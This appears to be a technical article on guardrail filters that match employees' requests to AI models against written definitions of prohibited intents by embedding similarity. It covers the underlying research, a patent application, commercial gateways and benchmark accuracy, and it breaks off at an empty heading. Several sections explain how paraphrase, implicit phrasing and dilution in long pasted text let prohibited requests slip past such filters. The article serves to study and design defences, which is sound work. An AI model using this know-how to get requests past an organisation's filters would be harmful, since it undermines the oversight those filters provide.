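# Matching requests to written definitions of prohibited intents by embedding similarity: how it works, how accurate it is, and how typos, paraphrase and implicit phrasing defeat it

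## What it means to match requests against written definitions

Many companies that let their staff use AI models have a filter that reads each request before the model receives it and can block it, warn the user or raise an alert. One way to build such a filter is to write plain-language descriptions of the kinds of request it should catch, then measure how close in meaning each incoming request is to those descriptions.

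Suppose a company defines a prohibited intent as "the user wants to share customer records outside the company", but has collected no examples of such requests. An employee then types "draft an email to our reseller with the full client list and everyone's phone numbers". A keyword search would miss this request because it shares no words with the definition except ones like "the" and "to". The filter has to catch it anyway, while allowing a colleague's request for a formula that counts customer records by region, even though that request repeats words from the definition.

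Both employees are writing about customer data, but with different intents. Intent here means what the writer of a request is trying to get done, not the topic the request mentions. The company's sentence is a category definition, which is a sentence or short paragraph in ordinary language that describes which requests belong to an intent category.

The filter compares a request with a definition using an encoder, a transformer network (the kind of neural network behind today's language models) that turns a text into a fixed-length list of numbers called an embedding. Texts with similar meanings should get similar embeddings. The filter computes the definition's embedding once and each request's embedding as it arrives, then scores the similarity of the two, usually by the cosine of the angle between them. If the score reaches a threshold the company has chosen, the filter flags the request.

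People who build these filters call the encoder frozen because they don't adjust its parameters, the numbers inside the network that training sets, to add a category. The encoder has already been trained to judge similarity of meaning in general, but not on requests labelled with categories such as "shares customer records outside the company". The filter is called zero-shot because it works without any labelled examples of its categories. Without a training step for these categories, the company has to accept the encoder's measure of similarity. If the encoder places texts close together mainly because they concern the same subject, a definition of a prohibited intent will also match harmless requests on that subject.

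Two measures of a filter's performance are recall, the share of prohibited requests it flags, and the false positive rate, the share of permitted requests it flags. If staff send 50 prohibited requests in a month and the filter flags 40, recall is 80%. If they also send 10,000 permitted requests and it flags 200, the false positive rate is only 2%, but false alarms outnumber correct flags five to one.

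### Where the idea comes from

Sorting texts by comparing them with the names of the classes is older than the transformer. Chang, Ratinov and colleagues introduced it as "dataless classification" in *Importance of Semantic Representation* (2008). A person can tell whether a post belongs in a forum on Macintosh software or one on electronics because they know what the names mean. An ordinary classifier treats the names as arbitrary codes and has to learn the difference from examples.

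Chang and colleagues used Wikipedia to represent the meaning of texts and class names. They treated each article as a concept and converted each text and class name into a list of weights that recorded how strongly its words were tied to each article. They then assigned each text to the class whose name had the closest list. This method was right 85.29% of the time on ten two-way choices between Usenet newsgroups, and 88.62% of the time on twenty two-way choices between categories of the website Yahoo! Answers. Comparing the words alone gave 65.73% and 66.79%, and a conventional classifier trained on ten labelled examples reached 71.71% and 84.34%.

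Chang and colleagues acknowledged that these were easy choices, such as baseball against politics or Mexican football against the interpretation of dreams. They also worked out why such a short description can be enough. They assumed that each class has an ideal point, and that every document is closer to the ideal point of its own class than to any other by at least a margin γ. The class name only approximates the ideal point, but by the triangle inequality it can be off by as much as γ/2 and every document still goes to the right class.

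A rough description is therefore enough when the classes are far apart, but the requests from the employee who wants to email the client list and the one who wants to count records by region are close together. With a small γ, the guarantee holds only for a definition that is placed almost exactly where it should be. Chang and colleagues expected this kind of difficulty where a category has a very specific definition that differs from the one Wikipedia, their background source, associates with its name. Their experiments also lacked a threshold for returning "none of these". A choice between two classes always has a winner, but a filter needs such a threshold because most requests to a company's AI model belong to no prohibited category. They did suggest a one-class version, a "baseball-classifier" that would pick out documents about baseball and ignore the rest.

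Yin, Hay and Roth (2019), in *Benchmarking Zero-shot Text Classification*, brought transformers to the problem. Much earlier work had trained on some of the classes and tested on the others. They defined zero-shot more strictly, so that the classifier never sees labelled data for any class. They also criticised the field for focusing almost entirely on topics, and added emotions and "situations", such as people needing shelter. One practical use they had in mind was recognising the intents of bank customers.

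For their own method, they trained BERT, an early transformer encoder, to decide whether one sentence follows from another. They wrote each label as a sentence, such as "the people there need shelter", and the model read it together with the text. A model that scores a pair in one reading like this is a joint scorer. An embedding filter instead encodes the request and the definition separately, then compares only the two resulting lists of numbers.

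With all classes unseen, the best combination of models classified 45.7% of texts correctly across ten topics, where giving the same answer every time would score 10%. It scored 25.2 out of 100 on emotions and 38.0 on situations, measured by F1, which penalises both missed cases and false alarms. The method most like an embedding filter added up ready-made word vectors for the text and for the label, then took the cosine between the two sums. It scored 35.7% on topics, 6.9 on emotions and 15.6 on situations. Yin and colleagues suspected that identifying emotions requires inference more than word matching, as in "when my brother was very late in arriving home from work", where the correct label is fear but no word in the text is close to it in meaning.

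Summed word vectors are much cruder than modern encoders, so these numbers do not apply to current systems. Still, the weak results outside topics suggest that intents may also be hard to match, since requests often don't state their purpose. Using definitions instead of label names can also lower accuracy. When Yin and colleagues replaced the label names with definitions from the dictionary WordNet, the combined model's accuracy on topics fell from 48.4% to 26.0%.

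### The WitnessAI patent application

The filter in the opening example closely follows a design in a US patent application, *User Configurable, Intention Driven Dynamic Guardrail System* (US 20260127216 A1). Ali, Spencer and colleagues (2026) describe the design on behalf of WitnessAI, which sells software for monitoring and controlling how employees use AI. The application was filed on 19 December 2025 and published on 7 May 2026.

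In the application's main claim, a database stores the rules separately from the model. Each rule consists of a label, a natural-language definition and an action. The model has learned to compare any text with any definition, without training on particular intent categories. The system intercepts each user request, fetches the rules, compares the request with the definitions and carries out the matching rule's action. It can block the request, let it through, issue a warning, send the request to a different AI model or pass it to the company's security monitoring. Further claims apply the same check to the model's replies, and let the system add up one user's intents over many requests and compare the total with a risk threshold.

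The rules are data, so an administrator can add, change or delete one while the system runs, and the system checks the next request against the new version. The application links this to "fixed model parameters encoding semantic comparison capabilities rather than specific intent category recognition", meaning that the model compares meanings and stays frozen when the rules change.

Claim 10 describes an encoder that represents the request and the definitions separately, as an embedding filter would, and a system that selects the highest score above a threshold. But the scores come from "an attention mechanism" of the encoder, which fits the embedding method less neatly. Attention is how a transformer relates the parts of its input to one another, so applying it across the request and definition would make the design more like a joint scorer. The wording seems broad enough to cover either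 design, so accuracy figures for plain cosine similarity may not apply to what WitnessAI has built.

Ali and colleagues also claim that the model finds the matching rule despite typographical errors, synonyms, paraphrasing and implicit language. Implicit language, or implicit phrasing, conveys a purpose without stating it. This is a strong claim, but the abstract, background section and patent claims describe no test set and give no supporting measurements, such as recall or a false positive rate. That is normal for a patent claim, which defines what an applicant wants to own. Applications are routinely published before any grant, and examiners judge whether an invention is new and non-obvious without testing it on misspelled requests.

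The claim is also loose, because it requires a match despite only "one or more of" the four alterations. A system that coped with typos but missed every implicit request would still fit the wording. There is little reason to expect a system that handles one alteration to handle the others. For example, a misspelled request usually still states its purpose, which an implicit request may never do.

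WitnessAI sells a product in which customers write rules of this kind. In its release notes of 11 November 2025, WitnessAI (2025) announced that policy authors could describe in natural language a policy's purpose, the users it covers and what they may do, and that a machine-learning tool would turn the description into better rules. One example is "Sharing code is not allowed, but sharing Regex is allowed" (a regex is a short search pattern for text). WitnessAI also warns against overlapping rules, such as "Executive compensation" and "Salary questions". It says the feature improves accuracy but gives no figures. WitnessAI probably built the tool because the wording of rules makes a real difference to the results. In its *GuardRail* documentation, it tells administrators to test every policy in a controlled environment before using it across an organisation.

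### What other products compare requests with

In most products that openly rely on embedding similarity, the administrator supplies an example list, a set of sample requests that represent a category, instead of a written definition. These products are gateways, software through which a company routes its traffic to AI models.

WSO2's *Semantic Prompt Guard* compares each prompt with lists of allowed and denied phrases by cosine similarity. WSO2 advertises that it can block a prompt close in meaning to a denied phrase even when the two use "completely different words". Cloud APIM's *Semantic contains*, a guardrail for the Otoroshi gateway, works similarly, using a small encoder that runs locally. In its documentation, the listed phrase "how to hack a system" catches the request "Tell me how to break into a computer". In API7's *Semantic Screening Guardrails*, the AISIX gateway scores each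 message separately so that unrelated conversation does not dilute a short violation. It checks the message against denied examples first, then against examples of approved topics if the administrator has supplied any.

Other requests tend to resemble an example, such as "Email this client list to our reseller", in form. A definition, such as "The user wants to share customer records outside the company", describes requests in the third person and may cover cases that nobody thought to list. The similarity calculation is the same for both, and in practice administrators mix them. Kong, another gateway company, released its *AI Semantic Prompt Guard* plugin in September 2024 and describes it as permitting or blocking prompts "based on a list of similar prompts". But the list of denied prompts in Kong's tutorial, *Use AI Semantic Prompt Guard plugin to govern your LLM traffic*, contains entries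 like "Guidance on violating company IT policies", which is a short category definition rather than something a user would type.

Amazon's Bedrock, a service for running AI models, requires a definition of up to 200 characters for every topic that a customer wants to deny, according to AWS's *GuardrailTopic*. AWS's *Block denied topics to help remove harmful content* also allows up to five sample phrases per topic. A system that accepts written definitions need not use a frozen encoder. Optimizely accepts written rules for its Opal assistant, splits each into at most five parts and trains a classifier for each part. Databricks' *Configure guardrails for Unity AI Gateway endpoints* describes guardrails in which a language model evaluates the request against the policy.

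### Why the method appeals

Much of the method's appeal is its low cost. The definitions or examples rarely change, so the filter can store and reuse their embeddings. Once API7's gateway has cached the examples, each check takes one call to the embedding model, even when it covers several messages. Cloud APIM makes no outside call and describes its guardrail as fast and free, apart from some extra load on the processor. Having a language model read the policy for each request takes more computation. UiPath's *September 2026* release notes (2026) introduce a guardrail of that type, and every check is a language model call, which customers pay for on top of the agent's own usage.

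How quickly a rule can be added matters at least as much to a security team. If staff start pasting customer records into a new service, an administrator can write one sentence describing this, and the filter will compare every later request with it. A trained classifier would first need labelled examples and a training run. The new rule can start blocking requests within moments, but it still needs testing, because its recall and false positive rate are unknown until somebody measures them. API7 tells administrators to recalibrate the threshold whenever the examples, traffic or embedding model change.

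## How an encoder scores a request against the definitions

The filter has to use the same encoder for requests and definitions, because embeddings from two different encoders are not comparable. A company that changes its encoder therefore has to recompute the embeddings of all its definitions.

### From text to score

The encoder first splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. A common word is usually a single token, while a rare or misspelled one breaks into several. The encoder looks up a vector (a list of numbers) for each token and passes these vectors through a stack of layers, 12 or 24 in BERT. In every layer, attention mixes information from the other tokens into each vector, so the vector for "list" in "the full client list" also reflects the word "client".

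The last layer gives one vector per token, so a request of 20 tokens produces 20 vectors and a definition of 12 tokens produces 12. The filter can't compare these sets directly, so it first combines each into a single vector, a step called pooling. In *Sentence-BERT*, Reimers and Gurevych (2019) tried averaging the token vectors, taking the largest value across tokens at each vector position, and keeping only the vector of a marker that BERT places at the start of every text. They made averaging the default.

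The filter then compares the pooled embeddings by their cosine. For two embeddings u and v,

cos(u, v) = (u · v) / (‖u‖ ‖v‖)

Here u · v means multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding up the products, and ‖u‖ is the length of u, the square root of the sum of its squared entries. Most filters first normalise each embedding, dividing it by its length so that its new length is 1. The denominator is then 1, so the cosine is just u · v.

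With stored definitions d₁ to dₙ, a request r and a threshold t, the rule is:

flag r if the maximum over i of cos(e(r), e(dᵢ)) is at least t

where e(r) is the embedding of r. API7's gateway applies the same rule to its denied examples and blocks any text that scores at or above the threshold on one of them.

Because the filter keeps only the highest score, adding a definition can raise a request's score but never lower it. At a fixed threshold, recall and the false positive rate can therefore only rise or stay the same as definitions are added. An administrator can't clear a wrongly flagged request by adding a description of something harmless. Even in API7's gateway, an approved example can't override a match with a denied one.

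### A worked example

Real embeddings have hundreds or thousands of entries, but this invented example uses three to show what can go wrong. Let d₁ = (0.6, 0.8, 0) be the embedding of "the user wants to share customer records outside the company", and let d₂ = (0, 0.6, 0.8) be the embedding of "the user wants to build a profile of a named customer". All vectors in the example have length 1.

The employee's request for an email to the reseller with the full client list has the embedding (0.8, 0.6, 0). Its cosine with d₁ is 0.8 × 0.6 + 0.6 × 0.8 + 0 × 0 = 0.96. The colleague's request for a formula to count customer records by region is a related permitted request, meaning a harmless request on the same topic as a prohibited category. Someone else also wants to share the records, but writes "our reseller needs to know who we sell to and how to ring them, can you write it up for her".

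| Request | Embedding | Cosine with d₁ | Cosine with d₂ | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain prohibited request | (0.8, 0.6, 0) | 0.96 | 0.36 | 0.96 |
| Related permitted request | (0.6, 0.64, 0.48) | 0.872 | 0.768 | 0.872 |
| Reworded prohibited request | (0.96, 0.28, 0) | 0.80 | 0.168 | 0.80 |

A threshold of 0.80 catches both prohibited requests but also blocks the colleague with the formula. At 0.85, the filter misses the reworded request and still blocks the colleague. At 0.90, it lets the colleague through but catches only the plain request. No threshold gets all three right, because the permitted request scores between the two prohibited ones. API7's *Calibrate Semantic Screening Guardrails* reports some overlap of this kind for all five encoders the company tested.

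A different definition could change the order of the scores. If the administrator found a wording whose embedding was (0.936, 0.352, 0), the prohibited requests would score 0.96 and 0.997 and the permitted one 0.787, so a threshold of 0.9 would separate them. But the administrator controls only the wording, and the encoder's training determines what embedding that wording gets.

### Why training makes the cosine meaningful

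If a transformer has only been trained to predict missing words, as BERT is at first, the cosine between its vectors is a poor measure of how similar two sentences are. Reimers and Gurevych compared cosines with human ratings of sentence similarity, using a rank correlation on which 100 is perfect agreement. Across seven datasets, the correlation was 54.81 for averaged BERT vectors and 29.19 for the start marker's vector. Averaged GloVe vectors, an older kind that gives each word the same numbers in every sentence, did better, at 61.32. After they trained BERT further on labelled sentence pairs, its correlation rose to 74.89.

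The embeddings from an encoder that hasn't been trained for similarity all point in nearly the same direction. *Embedding Cosine Measures Text Length Before It Measures Homogenization*, a 2026 study, found that random pairs of comments had an average cosine of 0.924 under DeBERTa, a successor to BERT without similarity training. With random pairs scoring that high, a filter has very little range in which to tell a match from a coincidence.

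Contrastive training spreads the embeddings out. It starts from pairs of texts that belong together, such as a question and a passage that answers it. The training program takes a batch of N pairs and computes the cosine between one text and its own partner, s₁, and between that text and the partners of all the other pairs, s₂ to sₙ (with n = N). The loss, the number that training tries to reduce, is

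loss = −log [ exp(s₁/τ) / (exp(s₁/τ) + exp(s₂/τ) + … + exp(sₙ/τ)) ]

where τ, the temperature, controls how much small differences count. Suppose there are only two pairs and τ is 0.05. If the text has a cosine of 0.8 with its partner and 0.6 with the other text, the fraction is 0.98 and the loss is close to zero. If both cosines are 0.8, the fraction is 0.5 and the loss is 0.69. Training adjusts the encoder's parameters to reduce the loss, which pulls partners together and pushes other texts apart.

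In *SimCSE*, Gao, Yao and Chen (2021) analysed why this helps. As the number of unrelated texts grows, the loss splits into one term that pulls partners together and another that pushes all other texts apart. They showed that the second term makes embeddings vary more evenly across directions. *GRACE* (2025) still describes this kind of loss as the usual way to train text embeddings, with a query, a relevant document and a set of irrelevant ones.

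Random pairs of comments had an average similarity of 0.924 under DeBERTa, compared with 0.111 under mpnet and 0.520 under BGE, two encoders trained for similarity. A single direction accounted for 32% of the variation among DeBERTa's embeddings, but only 3–4% with mpnet and BGE.

The gap between 0.111 and 0.520 also shows that the same cosine can mean different things with different encoders. The loss depends only on differences between cosines, so adding the same amount to all of them would leave it unchanged. Training therefore teaches an encoder to rank the right partner above the others, but doesn't determine what score a good match should get. When API7 ran the same English requests through five encoders, the highest score for an unrelated, harmless request was 0.198 with OpenAI's text-embedding-3-large and 0.542 with Google's gemini-embedding-001. A threshold of 0.5 would block none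 of the unrelated requests with the OpenAI encoder but at least one with Google's.

### What the training pairs reward

An encoder learns whatever kind of similarity its training pairs have in common. Sun, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, reviewed the usual sources of these pairs. One is search data, which pairs queries with relevant documents and so rewards shared topics and words. Another is data on whether one sentence follows from another, which might pair a sentence about a boy jumping on a skateboard with one about him doing a trick on it. These pairs mostly reward literal descriptions of the same event. Sun and colleagues argue that neither source teaches an encoder much about implied meaning.

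Encoders can still learn that phrases with no words in common, such as "client list" and "customer records", are close in meaning. Gao and colleagues trained the same model on several kinds of sentence pairs and got the best results from pairs in which one sentence implies the other. Those pairs also had the lowest word overlap, at 39%, against 60% for pairs of duplicate questions from Quora. Encoders get much less training in recognising that two texts with different literal content serve the same purpose.

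Training also gives the encoder few examples of texts that share a topic but differ in purpose. Basic contrastive training pushes each text away from every other text in the batch except its partner. Most of those texts are about something else, so the encoder can reduce the loss a long way just by telling topics apart. Trainers can add "hard negatives", texts that resemble the right partner but are wrong. When Gao and colleagues added sentences that contradict the original, the correlation with human ratings rose from 84.9 to 86.2 on one benchmark. But a request to count customer records doesn't contradict a request to email them to a reseller, so training on contradictions doesn't directly push the two apart.

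In *Exploring Description-Augmented Dataless Intent Classification*, Hu, Khosmood and Edalat (2024) matched requests to descriptions such as "user wants to add a song to a playlist". They noticed that embeddings tended to capture the topic and the things a request mentions more than the action, which made requests to play a song easy to confuse with requests to add one to a playlist. This confusion is more serious in a filter than in a music app, because the action is often the only difference between a prohibited request and a permitted one.

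### Scoring the request and definition together

An embedding filter compresses the request into one embedding without using the definitions, so it may lose a detail that matters for only one definition. A joint scorer processes the request and a definition together, so attention can link, for example, "reseller" in the request with "outside the company" in the definition.

*BTZSC* (Aarab, 2026) compared several kinds of joint scorer with embedding models on 22 datasets. Some joint scorers, like the model Yin and colleagues trained, estimate whether the definition follows from the request. Others are rerankers, which search engines use to order a short list of results. Aarab gave the rerankers the text as the query and the class descriptions as the documents to rank.

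Reimers and Gurevych found that reading two texts together helped when the topic was absent from the training data. They compared arguments about gun control, gay marriage and the death penalty, counting two as similar only if they made similar claims for similar reasons. When the large models were trained on two topics and tested on the third, the joint model's scores had a correlation (×100) of 60.34 with human ratings, against 53.10 for separate encoding. The two designs were nearly level when the training data included all three topics. A filter with newly written definitions is closer to the unseen-topic case.

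The joint design costs far more to run, because none of the work can be done before the request arrives. *Once is Enough* (2022) gives formulas for the amount of computation in a transformer's attention module. For a request of q tokens, N definitions of c tokens each and vectors with d entries, the work per request is roughly:

- separate encoding: dq² + d²q
- joint scoring: N × (d(q + c)² + d²(q + c))

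With 100 definitions, 30 tokens in the request and in each definition, and 768-entry vectors (the size in the smaller version of BERT), separate encoding needs about 18 million operations per layer. Joint scoring needs about 3.8 billion, roughly 200 times as many. Separate encoding also computes 100 cosines, but these take only 76,800 multiplications in total. Doubling the number of definitions to 200 would double the joint scorer's work but barely change the embedding filter's.

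Reimers and Gurevych's timings show a similar gap. Finding the most similar pair among 10,000 sentences took about 65 hours with a joint model, which had to score nearly 50 million pairs, and about 5 seconds with separate encoding. That is 4.7 milliseconds per pair and half a millisecond per embedding. At those rates, the joint model would take almost half a second to compare a request with 100 definitions. Chips have become faster since the paper came out in 2019, but a joint model still has to process 100 pairs for each request, while the embedding filter encodes one text.

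A filter can reduce this computation by using cosines to pick a few likely definitions and giving only those to a joint scorer. In Hu and colleagues' tests, with 11 encoders and four datasets of 7 to 150 intents, the correct description had the highest cosine 74% of the time and was among the top three 91% of the time. With 100 definitions, scoring only the top three would cut the joint scorer's work by 97%, but the filter would miss the correct definition whenever the first step left it out.

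WitnessAI's patent claims mention an attention mechanism and could cover either design, but claim 11 fits joint scoring fairly well. In it, Ali and colleagues describe a processor that retrieves the rules, passes the request and the definitions to the model, and receives the scores back. If the model processes every definition again for each request, the computation per request will grow with the number of rules.

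The model in *Once is Enough* is a compromise between separate and joint encoding. It encodes the candidates in advance, as an embedding filter does, then applies a small amount of attention between the request and the stored vectors. By the paper's formula, with one stored vector per definition, the example with 100 definitions would take about four times the computation of separate encoding, compared with 200 times for joint encoding.

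### How much text to score at once

The filter's designer also has to choose how much text to encode at once. A user's request might be a single line, a line followed by a pasted 20-page report, or the latest message in a long conversation. An encoder will turn any of these into one embedding, up to its maximum length, but a short prohibited request has little influence on the embedding of a long text.

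A simplified calculation shows how much unrelated text can lower the score of a prohibited request. Suppose a message's embedding is the weighted average of its parts, and the request alone would score 0.96. Suppose also that the rest of the message has a cosine of 0 with both the request and the definition. If the request is a share w of the message, the score is 0.96w / √(w² + (1 − w)²). The score is 0.68 when the request is half of the message and 0.11 when it is a tenth.

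Averaging is a reasonable approximation of what real encoders do. Lee, Goel and Ramchandran (2024) found in *Quantifying Positional Biases in Text Embedding Models* that a weighted sum of a document's sentence embeddings accounted for about 88% of the variation in the embedding of the whole document. Unrelated texts also rarely have a cosine of exactly 0. Random pairs average about 0.5 with an encoder like BGE, so the score would fall less far, but still towards the level of ordinary unrelated requests.

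Lee and colleagues also inserted meaningless placeholder text into documents and measured how far the embedding moved. When the insertion was 20% as long as the original and came at the end, the average cosine similarity between the old and new embeddings was 0.96 to almost 1. The same insertion at the beginning lowered the cosine to between 0.82 and 0.98, depending on how the encoder represents word order. These figures don't translate directly into recall, because placeholder text isn't a request, but they show how little a short passage can change an embedding.

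The extra weight on the beginning appears with at least two methods of pooling. In *Information Representation Fairness in Long-Document Embeddings*, Schuhmacher, Michail and colleagues (2026) joined three to six Wikipedia articles into one document and varied their order. They tested one encoder that averages its token vectors and one that uses the start marker's vector. With both, whichever article came first was the best represented in the embedding of the whole document.

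A larger input limit doesn't solve the problem either. *Lost in a Single Vector* (2026) points out that modern encoders routinely accept 4,000 to 32,000 tokens but still lose a short relevant passage when they compress it into the same vector as the text around it. Variety seems to do more damage than length. *Pooling and Semantic Shift* (2026) compared long texts that repeat the same content with long texts that join different sentences. The embeddings were closer together when the sentences differed, which makes the texts harder to tell apart. A chat that moves between several tasks has this kind of variety.

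API7's gateway avoids this problem by scoring messages one at a time. By default it checks only the eight newest, so API7 advises administrators to set the limit to cover the longest conversation they need to screen. The company also warns that pasting a whole conversation into its test panel may give a different score from the gateway's, because the panel treats the paste as one text. A threshold chosen from such a test may therefore be wrong for the gateway.

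Even when the filter scores each message separately, a single message may contain a long document. The filter can split that document into passages and score each one. Evidence that this helps comes from guard models, which are language models trained to label requests or replies as safe or unsafe. *LongGuard* (Chen, Wu and Hu, 2026) tested 15 guard models on unsafe passages hidden in harmless Wikipedia text. Average recall fell from 76% at about 250 words to 25% at about 32,000. When copies of the unsafe passage filled the same length, recall fell only from 85% to 68%, so most of the loss came from dilution by harmless text. Checking the text in chunks, with settings matched to its length, improved the average result of six guard models by 22%. Guard models still miss passages in long texts even though they use attention over the whole text and don't have to compress it into one embedding,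 so replacing the encoder with a guard model would not remove the need to split long texts.

Splitting a request into smaller passages creates more chances for a false alarm, because one high score is enough to flag the whole request. If each harmless passage independently has a 1% chance of scoring above the threshold, a message of eight harmless passages has a 7.7% chance of being flagged. Very short texts can also carry too little meaning to score. API7 gives the example of a user who writes "ok, thanks" in a conversation restricted to approved topics. The gateway may refuse the message because it resembles none of the approved examples.

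Splitting can also separate the parts of a request that reveal its purpose. An employee might paste the client list in one message and write "now turn that into an email to Priya at our reseller" in the next. Only the two messages together show that customer records are leaving the company. A filter could score each message alone and then score the last two or three joined together, but this requires another embedding and causes some more false alarms.

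## Choosing an encoder: measured accuracy on ordinary requests

A company building a filter can choose from dozens of freely available encoders, but most of their published scores come from a different task. MTEB, the best-known benchmark, tests classification by training a small classifier on each encoder's embeddings with labelled examples. A filter that works from written definitions has no such examples and relies only on cosine similarity.

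The BTZSC benchmark, which Aarab published in March 2026, is much closer to the filter's conditions. It covers 38 models and 22 English datasets: 11 on topics, six on sentiment, three on intent and two on emotion. Six of the topic datasets concern offensive, sexist or toxic language. Each class has a short description, such as "The overall sentiment within the Amazon product review is positive". Aarab gave every model the same untuned descriptions and no labelled examples. An embedding model assigns each text to the class whose description has the highest cosine similarity to it.

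### How macro F1 works

BTZSC reports macro F1, which is built from recall and precision. Precision is the share of flagged requests that really are prohibited. F1 combines the two for one class:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Suppose staff send 100 requests, 10 of them prohibited, and a filter flags 16, of which 8 are prohibited. For the prohibited class, precision is 8/16 = 0.50, recall is 8/10 = 0.80 and F1 is 0.62. Of the 84 requests the filter lets through, 82 are permitted. For the permitted class, precision is 82/84 = 0.98, recall is 82/90 = 0.91 and F1 is 0.94. Macro F1 is the plain average of the two F1 scores, 0.78.

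This filter classifies 90 of the 100 requests correctly, but so does a filter that never flags anything. The filter that never flags has an F1 of 0 for the prohibited class and 0.95 for the permitted class, which gives it a macro F1 of only 0.47. Macro F1 shows the difference between the two filters because it weights rare and common classes equally.

### Results on intents

The table gives macro F1 for some of the 38 models, averaged over the three intent datasets and over all 22 datasets.

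| Model | Kind | Parameters | Intent | All datasets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| bert-large-uncased | Encoder without similarity training | 340 million | 0.15 | 0.30 |
| all-MiniLM-L6-v2 | Embedding model | 23 million | 0.41 | 0.37 |
| gte-modernbert-base | Embedding model | 149 million | 0.62 | 0.59 |
| gte-large-en-v1.5 | Embedding model | 434 million | 0.59 | 0.62 |
| e5-mistral-7b-instruct | Embedding model | 7 billion | 0.65 | 0.58 |
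| Qwen3-Embedding-8B | Embedding model | 8 billion | 0.59 | 0.59 |
| deberta-v3-large-nli | Joint scorer (entailment) | 304 million | 0.48 | 0.59 |
| Qwen3-Reranker-0.6B | Joint scorer (reranker) | 0.6 billion | 0.55 | 0.61 |
| Qwen3-Reranker-8B | Joint scorer (reranker) | 8 billion | 0.70 | 0.72 |
| Qwen3-8B | Language model | 8.2 billion | 0.48 | 0.66 |
| Mistral-Nemo-Instruct-2407 | Language model | 12.2 billion | 0.46 | 0.67 |

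The three encoders without similarity training scored 0.14 to 0.16 on intents, so they are useless for this job. Of the 11 embedding models, ten scored between 0.55 and 0.65, and all-MiniLM-L6-v2 came last by a wide margin. Some products still use it, including Cloud APIM's guardrail. The model is small and needs little compute, but encoders only a few times larger do much better. For example, gte-modernbert-base has 149 million parameters and scored 0.62.

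The largest joint scorer, a reranker, had the best result. The other five rerankers scored 0.30 to 0.55 on intents, and the 11 entailment models scored 0.27 to 0.48. Most joint scorers of ordinary size therefore did worse than embedding models of similar size, so adding a small reranker as a second stage may not make a filter more accurate.

The five language models with 3 to 12 billion parameters scored only 0.37 to 0.48 on intents. The two largest still beat every embedding model on the overall average, mainly because they did well on topics and toxicity. The overall average is a poor guide to choosing a filter's encoder because it includes 11 topic datasets and only three intent datasets.

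### Size and speed

Larger embedding models scored little better than smaller ones. Qwen3-Embedding averaged 0.58 over all datasets with 0.6 billion parameters and 0.59 with 8 billion, while Qwen's reranker rose from 0.61 to 0.72 over the same range. For each of the E5, BGE and GTE encoders, the base and large versions scored within 0.01 of each other on intents. This may be because a larger encoder still has to compress the request into one embedding before comparing it with anything, though Aarab's experiment doesn't test this.

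A lead of 0.02 or 0.03 on BTZSC is also no reason to prefer one embedding model to another. Aarab repeated the comparison on eight English tasks from MTEB, again without labelled examples, and checked whether the two benchmarks ranked the models in the same order. On a scale where 1 is the same order and 0 is no relation, the agreement was 0.69 for all models but only 0.31 among the embedding models, which could easily be chance with only 11 of them. Even these figures somewhat overstate the agreement, because three of the eight tasks (Banking77, MASSIVE's intents and the IMDB film reviews) are also in BTZSC.

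Aarab plotted accuracy against speed but did not give times in milliseconds. Most models that beat the median on both were embedding models, and gte-reranker-modernbert-base was the only reranker with a comparable balance. The larger language models were accurate but slow.

Marín (2026), in *ZeroPoint*, timed several decision systems on lists of 4 to 9 options. On a two-core processor, Semantic Router, an open-source library that matches texts by embedding similarity, took a median of 17 milliseconds. An entailment model that scored each option separately took 1,697 milliseconds. Language models from Anthropic and OpenAI, which run on the companies' own servers, took between 778 and 2,329 milliseconds.

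A joint scorer can be much faster if it reads all the options at once. Stekel (2026), in *Joint or Per-Option?*, trained a family of such models called Crivo. The smallest, with 17 million parameters, took a median of 13.5 milliseconds per request on 16 processor threads, compared with 728 for an entailment model that read the options one by one. But when a model reads the options together, they can influence one another. When Stekel shuffled them, the Crivo models changed 12% to 23% of their answers. In a filter, the order of the rules could therefore decide whether a request gets through. This can't happen with cosine similarity, because the filter scores each definition separately.

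### The datasets closest to prohibited intents

Most of BTZSC has little to do with what a company's filter must detect. Judging whether a film review is positive, for example, is very different from judging whether an employee is trying to leak customer records. Seven of the datasets are more relevant. Banking77 contains short customer queries to a bank, sorted into 77 intents, and MASSIVE contains commands to a voice assistant, sorted into 59. A third dataset contains social media posts, labelled by whether the writer meant to offend. The other four contain comments from Wikipedia's discussion pages, labelled by whether they are insulting, obscene, threatening or toxic in any way.

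| Model | Banking77 | MASSIVE | Intent to offend | Insult | Obscenity | Threat | Any toxicity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| all-MiniLM-L6-v2 | 0.43 | 0.33 | 0.47 | 0.32 | 0.50 | 0.26 | 0.51 |
| gte-modernbert-base | 0.64 | 0.61 | 0.63 | 0.63 | 0.52 | 0.15 | 0.48 |
| gte-large-en-v1.5 | 0.63 | 0.57 | 0.56 | 0.75 | 0.82 | 0.38 | 0.82 |
| e5-mistral-7b-instruct | 0.65 | 0.63 | 0.67 | 0.40 | 0.33 | 0.09 | 0.37 |
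| Qwen3-Embedding-8B | 0.71 | 0.65 | 0.40 | 0.31 | 0.39 | 0.27 | 0.47 |
| Qwen3-Reranker-8B | 0.69 | 0.67 | 0.74 | 0.82 | 0.88 | 0.58 | 0.86 |
| Mistral-Nemo-Instruct-2407 | 0.35 | 0.36 | 0.65 | 0.88 | 0.91 | 0.83 | 0.85 |

On Banking77 and MASSIVE, the good embedding models score close to the best reranker, and Qwen3-Embedding-8B beats it on Banking77. These results are impressive, given that the models choose among 77 or 59 classes with only a line of text for each. But most of the intents concern different subjects, such as a lost card and an exchange rate, so an encoder can often choose correctly by recognising the subject.

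The same Qwen encoder did little better than guessing at detecting intent to offend. Its average recall over the two classes was 0.52, and always giving the same answer would score 0.50. A post's subject doesn't help here, because two posts about the same group of people can differ only in what the writer meant. This task is much more like telling a prohibited request from a related permitted one.

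The toxicity results are more erratic. e5-mistral-7b-instruct had the best intent average of any embedding model but scored 0.37 on general toxicity, while gte-large-en-v1.5 scored 0.82. On threats, a program that never reports one would score a little under 0.5, and all 11 embedding models scored lower than that. e5-mistral-7b-instruct classified only 9% of the comments correctly, with an average recall of 0.53 over the two classes. Since threats are the rarer class, these figures imply that it labelled more than 90% of the harmless comments as threats.

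These failures probably exaggerate how badly the encoders would do in a filter. The two classes in each toxicity dataset are a property and its absence, such as "toxic" and "non-toxic", so their descriptions share most of their words. Cosine similarity handles negation poorly, and a small constant advantage for one description is enough to put nearly every comment in the same class. A filter can instead score the request against "the comment contains a threat" alone, with a threshold that allows for the high scores of harmless comments. BTZSC doesn't report how well this would work.

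### A forced choice is easier than filtering

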